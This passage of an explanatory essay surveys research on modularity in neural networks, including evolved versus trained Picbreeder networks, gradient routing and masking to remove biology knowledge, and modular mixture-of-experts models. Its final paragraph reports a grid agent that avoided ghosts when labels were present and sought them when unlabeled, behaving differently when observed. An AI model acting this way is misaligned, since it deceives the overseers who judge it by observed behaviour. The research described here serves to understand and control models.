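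Layers can give gradient descent a somewhat similar property. Suppose the effective connection from an input to an output is w = ab, the product of weights in two layers. Under plain gradient descent with very small steps, w changes at a rate proportional to a² + b². This sum is 0.02 if both weights are 0.1 and 2 if both are 1, so the stronger connection changes 100 times as fast for the same gradient with respect to w. Weak connections may therefore stay weak unless the data makes them useful. Adam reduces this effect because it enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients.

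### Noise and robustness

Modules can keep damage from spreading, so selection for robustness might favor them. Lorenz and colleagues describe simulated networks that developed nested modules when selection favored stable dynamics. Gradient noise disturbs a network during training and might also encourage modularity, because it tends to favor weights at which small disturbances do little harm.

If independent random noise with variance σ² affects every weight, the average loss rises by approximately

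½σ² tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. For the two small networks in the table above, this sum is the same. With independent inputs of variance one and a loss of half the squared error, it is 8 for both, so this kind of noise does not favor the separate wiring. Real gradient noise is larger in some directions than in others, which might favor one arrangement, but not necessarily the modular one.

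### Selection for evolvability

Modules may evolve because they make later adaptation easier. Kim and colleagues call this an emerging consensus but say the theory is still incomplete. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes a simulation in which logic circuits evolved in several different environments at once. Without extinctions, the circuits became highly fit but not modular. Modules emerged when extinctions left some environments empty, probably because lineages that adapted quickly could take over the empty environments.

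The standard objection is that natural selection cannot favor a trait that is harmful now because it will be useful later. A mutation that slightly harms its carriers will tend to disappear before the environment changes and makes it useful. Even if the mutation is harmless, its advantage may be too small or too distant to matter. Clune and colleagues add that selection for evolvability cannot begin until a population has enough modularity to speed up its adaptation.

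Sexual reproduction creates another difficulty. If a gene variant makes other mutations more useful, recombination can separate it from those mutations, which then spread without it. This difficulty is smaller for organisms that reproduce asexually, or for a variant that lies close on the chromosome to the genes it affects.

One reply is that environments change repeatedly, so the benefit is not always in the distant future. Suppose the environment changes every 1,000 generations and poorly adapted organisms have 1% lower fitness. A lineage that adapts in 3 generations instead of 65 avoids this loss for 62 generations per cycle. Its average advantage is 0.01 × 62/1,000, or about 0.06% per generation.

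That does not explain how the lineage survives until the environment changes. *Fruit of Preterition* suggests that chance can protect it. Random differences in reproduction hide a fitness difference s unless s is at least about 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size, a measure of how strongly chance affects the population. A costly mutation can therefore persist and eventually spread if

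1/δw ≤ Nₑ ≤ 1/s

where s is its immediate cost and δw is its longer-term advantage. With the 0.06% advantage above and a cost of 0.01%, the effective population would have to be between about 1,600 and 10,000. The post describes this argument as very heuristic, and it says that clear cases of evolution sacrificing individual fitness for long-term gains seem uncommon.

A less demanding reply is that most changes that increase evolvability are harmless or immediately useful. For example, a spare copy of a gene may be harmless today and allow a new function to evolve later. Connection costs could likewise create the first modules, which selection for evolvability might then improve. On this account the objection is still largely right, since the change does not initially spread because of its future benefits. But the reply does explain how evolvability can increase without any sacrifice.

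Gradient descent usually trains one network, so there are no competing lineages among which the most adaptable could survive. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that adaptation does not require populations or reproduction, but a process without them need not favor evolvability. Lorenz and colleagues' theory also requires individuals to exchange genetic material, which has no equivalent in ordinary training. Developers choose among architectures and training methods, and may prefer those that make fine-tuning easier, but this selection happens between training runs.

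There is, however, a weak pressure toward adaptability within a run. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients for two batches. After one step on each, averaged over the two possible orders, the weights have changed by approximately

−η(g₁ + g₂) + ½η²∇(g₁ · g₂)

The last term moves the weights toward a point where the two gradients are better aligned, so that learning from one batch also helps with the other. This is a form of evolvability that arises without lineages. But aligned gradients mean that the behaviors in the two batches change together, so the effect could reduce conflicts between behaviors while making them harder to edit separately. The effect is also small, because it depends on the square of the step size.

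### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between evolved and trained networks, using a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each image came from a small network that took a pixel's position and output its color. The site set no target image. Visitors chose one or more parents from 15 images, and the site mutated the parents' networks to produce the next generation. Mutations could change weights or add neurons and connections.

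Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two networks produced effectively identical images.

The two networks were organized very differently inside. Each neuron has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display its activity as an image. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in an early layer, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network had a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the left and right sides of its images did not match until the final layer.

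The researchers also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, many weights had orderly effects, such as making the mouth taller or closing one eye in a wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways with no clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues selected the examples they showed, but they say these are representative and published the full set. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images.

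According to the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, training toward a fixed objective tends to produce networks with two faults. A fractured network computes the same thing separately in several places. In an entangled network, functions that should be independent affect one another, which causes side effects.

Gradient descent may not be the main cause. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than those that first produced the images, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the method of changing the weights. The order of learning may matter too. The skull image's ancestors were symmetrical long before they resembled a skull, so later features could build on that symmetry.

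Picbreeder also had competing lineages, which ordinary training lacks. A network whose mutations produced orderly variations would have been more likely to have offspring that visitors wanted to keep. The evolved skull may therefore be a product of selection for evolvability.

One-image networks are weak evidence about large models. A network that draws one skull never has to apply symmetry to another face, so it gains little from a single, reusable representation of symmetry. A language model has to apply arithmetic or grammar to many different examples. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might lead a network to unify its representations, though it might also just add more fragments. They leave this experiment to future work.

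Their examples from language models are suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but gave the wrong total every time for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. But in April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the numbers at given positions in a sequence, yet failed the same task with words all three times. The researchers point out that even when such failures disappear, the same fractured organization could remain hidden, as it does in the trained skull. They are right, so only evidence from inside the models can settle the question.

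The evidence from inside networks is mixed. The small networks that learned a separate adder for each of two pairs of numbers were fractured, but removing one adder left the other almost intact, so the adders were not badly entangled. The separation between grammar and formal reasoning in large language models also counts against complete entanglement. But the side effects of steering and fine-tuning show that many narrower behaviors are linked.

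Changing one weight at a time is also a harsh test of whether a network is editable, because an editor can combine changes so that their unwanted effects cancel. Kumar and colleagues did vary weights along random directions and still found disorder in the trained skull, but those directions weren't chosen to cancel side effects. A fairer test would be to calculate the smallest weight change that makes the mouth taller without altering the rest of the skull, and compare the size of that change in the two networks, relative to the size of their weights. If the trained network needed a much larger change, its tangled organization would make it harder to edit. If the sizes were similar, the disorder would mainly make the network harder for people to understand.

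## Networks trained to be modular

Ordinary gradient descent does little to separate a network's behaviors, but developers can train for separation. They can reserve certain weights for a chosen body of knowledge, or add a constraint that favors separate parts and see which parts form. Both approaches require more computing or reduce general performance.

### Sending chosen data to chosen weights

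Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. The network computes its output as usual, but a mask changes the gradient on its way back through the layers:

g_v = Σ_u α_vu g_u (∂u/∂v)

Here g_v is the gradient of the loss with respect to unit v, and the sum runs over the units u that v feeds into. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting a connection's α to 0 for certain examples stops their gradients from passing through it. This lets a developer confine one subject to a reserved part of the network and delete that part after training.

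Cloud and colleagues tried this on a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and sent the gradients for those tokens to 80 feed-forward units in each of eight layers. Deleting the units at first did more harm on general text, where the loss rose by 1.94, than on virology text, where it rose by 1.69. The virology knowledge proved partly separable only after the researchers repaired the model by fine-tuning it briefly on general text. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training on two virology examples, but the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text than before the deletion, equivalent to a perplexity about 20% and 3% higher.

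When Cloud and colleagues left the 20 chosen tokens out of the test, the loss on virology text was still 0.17 higher, so the reserved units had learned more than those words. The researchers call this absorption. Once the reserved units handle part of a subject, they also reduce errors on related text, which leaves less for other weights to learn.

Absorption helps when labels are incomplete. In a small model trained on children's stories, when only some of the stories about forests and trees had labels, gradient routing removed knowledge of those stories better than data filtering, which leaves the labeled examples out of training. Gradient routing also worsened the model's performance on other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed.

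Absorption can also cause side effects. In another model, the researchers confined the token "California" to a single entry of the activations. The tokens most closely aligned with that entry then included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". A developer would therefore have difficulty removing California without also affecting Oregon.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, which masks the gradients of weights rather than activations. This is less disruptive because blocking a gradient at an activation also alters the gradients of earlier weights. The method treats each example according to its label.

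| Label | Change during training | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to remove | Gradients of the general weights set to zero | Reserved weights |
| Other subject | Reserved weights set to zero while the network computes its output | General weights |
| Uncertain or none | None | All weights |

The second rule gives the network practice at working without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does less damage.

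The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, where 3.7% of the text came from biology articles. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given loss on other subjects, the model trained with masking was worse at biology than either of the models trained on filtered data.

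The loss on general subjects was slightly higher than in a model trained on everything, equivalent to wasting about 5% of the compute. The loss on medicine, chemistry and environmental topics also rose, ending between the losses of the two filtered models, which were both higher than the unfiltered model's. Some of this damage probably comes from losing the biology itself, since knowing biology helps a model predict medical text. If so, no method could remove all the biology without making the model worse at medicine.

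Shilov and colleagues also tested how quickly further training restored a model's knowledge of biology. A model that had unlearned it through RMU, a method applied after ordinary training, recovered in 50 steps. The masked model took 350 steps, as many as the strictly filtered one. This suggests that masking had largely prevented the general weights from learning biology, rather than suppressing what they had learned. However, all these results are based on loss, because the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous knowledge.

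In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 0.7% of that unlabeled text. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The loss in English performance was larger than in the Wikipedia test. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, the masked model performed about as well in English as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training.

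### Experts that share a document

Gradient routing needs someone to label what to isolate. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) looked for a way to form modules without such labels. They started from a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts. A small part of the network, called the router, picks a few experts for each token.

Experts in a standard model of this kind do not correspond to subjects. They tend to specialize in things like prepositions or punctuation, so a single math problem can use most of them. EMO makes all the tokens in a document share one pool of experts. If p_t is the list of probabilities that the router gives the experts at token t, the pool consists of the d experts with the highest average

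(1/T) Σ_t p_t

over the document's T tokens. Each token must then choose its experts from this pool. The pool's size varies at random from document to document, so that the finished model can work with subsets of different sizes.

EMO has 14 billion parameters, uses about 1 billion of them for each token, and has 128 experts per layer. It was trained on 1 trillion tokens. To test it, Wang and colleagues used a few examples from a subject to find the experts the router favored, then deleted the rest. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered accuracy on that subject by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The same reductions lowered a standard mixture-of-experts model's accuracy by about 10 and 15 points.

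These losses are more significant than they sound, because the full model's scores were modest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where guessing scores 25%, EMO scored 42.8% with all its experts and 39.9% with 12.5% of them. It lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. The subsets also did poorly on MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category, which Wang and colleagues left out of the averages because it does not represent a single subject.

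With all experts available, EMO was close to the standard model but slightly worse on four of five measures.

| Test | Standard model (%) | EMO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K math problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

A developer may not have to train a modular model from scratch. Wang and colleagues trained a standard model on 1 trillion tokens and imposed the shared pools only for a final 50 billion. With a quarter of its experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO.

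Showing that a subset of experts works well alone doesn't show that deleting it would cleanly remove one ability. Suppose math and history each use 32 experts and share 16. Either set of 32 would work well alone, so both subjects would pass Wang and colleagues' test. But deleting the math experts would also delete half of the history experts, and it might not remove math if other experts could also do it.

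Some evidence suggests the overlap is smaller in EMO than in a standard model. Wang and colleagues compared the average use of experts across 24 kinds of web document. The cosine similarity between most pairs was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. Early layers showed little division by subject in either model, so deletions there would be more likely to affect many subjects. The researchers suggest disabling the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children. Doing so would test separability if someone also measured what else changed.

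### Fewer and shorter connections

Weight-sparse training limits a network to very few connections, for example by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the earlier example of two small networks that behave identically, a limit of four connections would rule out the one with tangled wiring.

Training sparse networks is inefficient because graphics processors multiply whole matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a network with 10 million working weights needs matrices with 10 billion entries. Without special hardware, each training step takes about as much computation as one for an ordinary network of 10 billion weights. Pruning a network after training avoids most of this computation, but the pruned image classifiers described earlier were still hard to divide into clusters. Limiting connections also doesn't determine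 which behaviors end up separated.

A penalty on long connections is a gentler way to get a sparse network. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used one in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. They gave every unit a position on a plane and added this penalty to the loss:

λ Σ log[(d_ij − 0.95)|w_ij| + 1]

Here d_ij is the length of the connection between units i and j, which ranges from 1 to about 1.41. The factor in front of the weight is therefore about nine times as large for the longest connections as for the shortest. Because of the logarithm, the penalty is lower for a single strong connection than for several weak ones with the same total weight. If the factor in front is 1, the penalty is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, for two weights of size 1 and ln 3, or about 1.10, for one weight of size 2. Weight decay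 penalizes the single strong connection more. During training, the units also swap places when that lowers the penalty.

In one task, an agent on a four-by-four grid had to reach the correct one of two keys. One module formed for moving up and down and another for moving left and right, although nobody had specified any modules. Soligo and colleagues disabled each module by replacing its weights with large negative numbers. In a lightly penalized network, disabling the up/down module cut up/down moves by 91%, and disabling the left/right module cut left/right moves by 42%. The agent's success rate fell from 99% to 40% without the up/down module and to 16% without the left/right module.

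Much of that fall is indirect, because an agent that can't move up or down can't reach a key in another row. But the modules were not fully separate, since both relied on the input that identified the correct key. A more strongly penalized network had cleaner modules. It succeeded 94% of the time before the intervention, and disabling one module cut its up/down moves by 95%.

In tasks with moving obstacles, disabling a module did not increase the share of moves that ended in failure. The researchers conclude that the remaining modules could still make sound decisions. This is plausible, but an agent that wanders longer makes more harmless moves, which lowers the share that end in failure even if the agent steers no better.

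When modules first appeared, the success rate was 0.8% lower in the key task and about 12% lower in the two obstacle tasks. Training took 17% longer on average, but the finished networks had roughly 90% to 97% fewer parameters.

### Noise that grows with activity

Noise, like a connection cost, can make a network modular. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained small networks to apply a separate nonlinear function to each of four inputs and send each result to its own output. Ordinary training mixed the four calculations. Adding the same amount of noise to every unit did not separate them, because on average it acts like a penalty on squared weights, which does not favor separate wiring over mixed wiring. But when noise increased with a unit's activity, the network formed four separate channels.

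The researchers then replaced the noise with a penalty that has a similar effect:

Σ w² |h|^a

The sum runs over all connections, w is the connection's weight, and h is the activity of the unit it comes from. The exponent a is 1 or 2, depending on how fast the noise grows.

The same pair of small networks shows how the penalty can favor separation. Suppose a is 1 and only one input is active, with a value of 1. In the separate wiring, one hidden unit has an activity of 1, so the penalty is 1. In the tangled wiring, each hidden unit has an activity of 1/√2, so the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. This advantage can disappear if both inputs are often active. In the main experiments, modules also depended on nonlinear units, and a network of purely linear units stayed mixed.

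The networks could mix information where the task required it. When the task combined two inputs before applying the functions, the network combined them in its first layer and kept the channels apart afterward. When the task combined the outputs instead, the network mixed them only in its last layer.

Qian and colleagues used the wiring to judge separation and did not test it by ablation. Earlier studies showed that clusters can be misleading, but that problem arises when clusters remain connected. If two channels have no connections between them, changing the weights in one cannot affect the other's output.

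This method has two drawbacks. Stronger noise made the modules clearer but the answers less accurate. The amount of training data needed also grew exponentially with the number of separate functions, because the network had to learn that each output did not depend on the other functions' inputs. In the paper's approximate formula, the data needed is proportional to D × m^D, where D is the number of functions and m depends on how finely the data must cover each input. If m is 5, going from four functions to eight multiplies the data needed by 1,250. A language model has far more than eight behaviors, so the method alone is unlikely to separate them all.

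### Training out tangled representations

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to prevent the fractured, entangled organization that Kumar and colleagues found in their trained skull network. They added a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, or UFO. It is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Here it receives the activity patterns of the main network, whose loss becomes

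L = L_task + λ L_rec

where L_rec is the reconstruction error. The main network must therefore do its task with activity patterns that are easy to compress. The autoencoder learns mainly from the activity it already reconstructs well. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular patterns, and the pressure to change them would weaken.

The researchers trained networks to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder, the site that also produced the skull. With the extra loss, more units showed symmetrical patterns that matched the butterfly's shape, but the networks drew its small body slightly less accurately. The results varied with the random starting weights.

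They also trained a small network built like a language model on division with remainders, a task on which such networks often memorize the training examples long before they learn the general rule. With weight decay alone, the network typically took 98,000 steps to learn the rule. The best version of the new method took 8,000, though these counts exclude the work of training the autoencoder.

Faster learning of a general rule suggests that the network is less fractured, but it is little evidence about entanglement. Even regular activity patterns can be hard to edit separately. If ten units all contained the outline of the whole butterfly, an autoencoder could compress them easily, yet changing any of them might alter both wings and the body. One version of the method did produce many redundant units. Comparing the smallest clean edits, as suggested for the skull networks, would test entanglement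 more directly.

### Behaviors that nobody labeled

EMO, connection costs and activity-dependent noise all produced modules without labels for the behaviors, but those modules followed divisions already present in the data. EMO's experts specialized by document subject, and the small networks split according to inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues found that even ordinary networks share fewer weights between tasks with different inputs and outputs, so these behaviors were probably among the easier ones to separate.

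Honesty and politeness can both affect the same answer, and none of these pressures does much to separate them. EMO might have some effect, because a document usually has one author as well as one subject. Its pools could come to reflect differences between careful and careless writers, though nobody has shown that they do.

The best evidence that training can separate behaviors with the same inputs and outputs comes from a method that uses labels. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid with two goals, a diamond and a ghost, which it reached with the same four moves. The network had one expert for each goal. When a label showed which goal the agent had reached, the researchers sent the gradient only to the matching expert. Otherwise, they trained the whole network normally. After training, using the diamond expert alone made the agent seek diamonds. With labels for 5% of the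 goals the agent reached, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts when labels were available and to seek nearby ghosts when labels were unavailable. Routing avoided this with few labels, but the researchers still had to know in advance that they wanted to isolate ghost-seeking.
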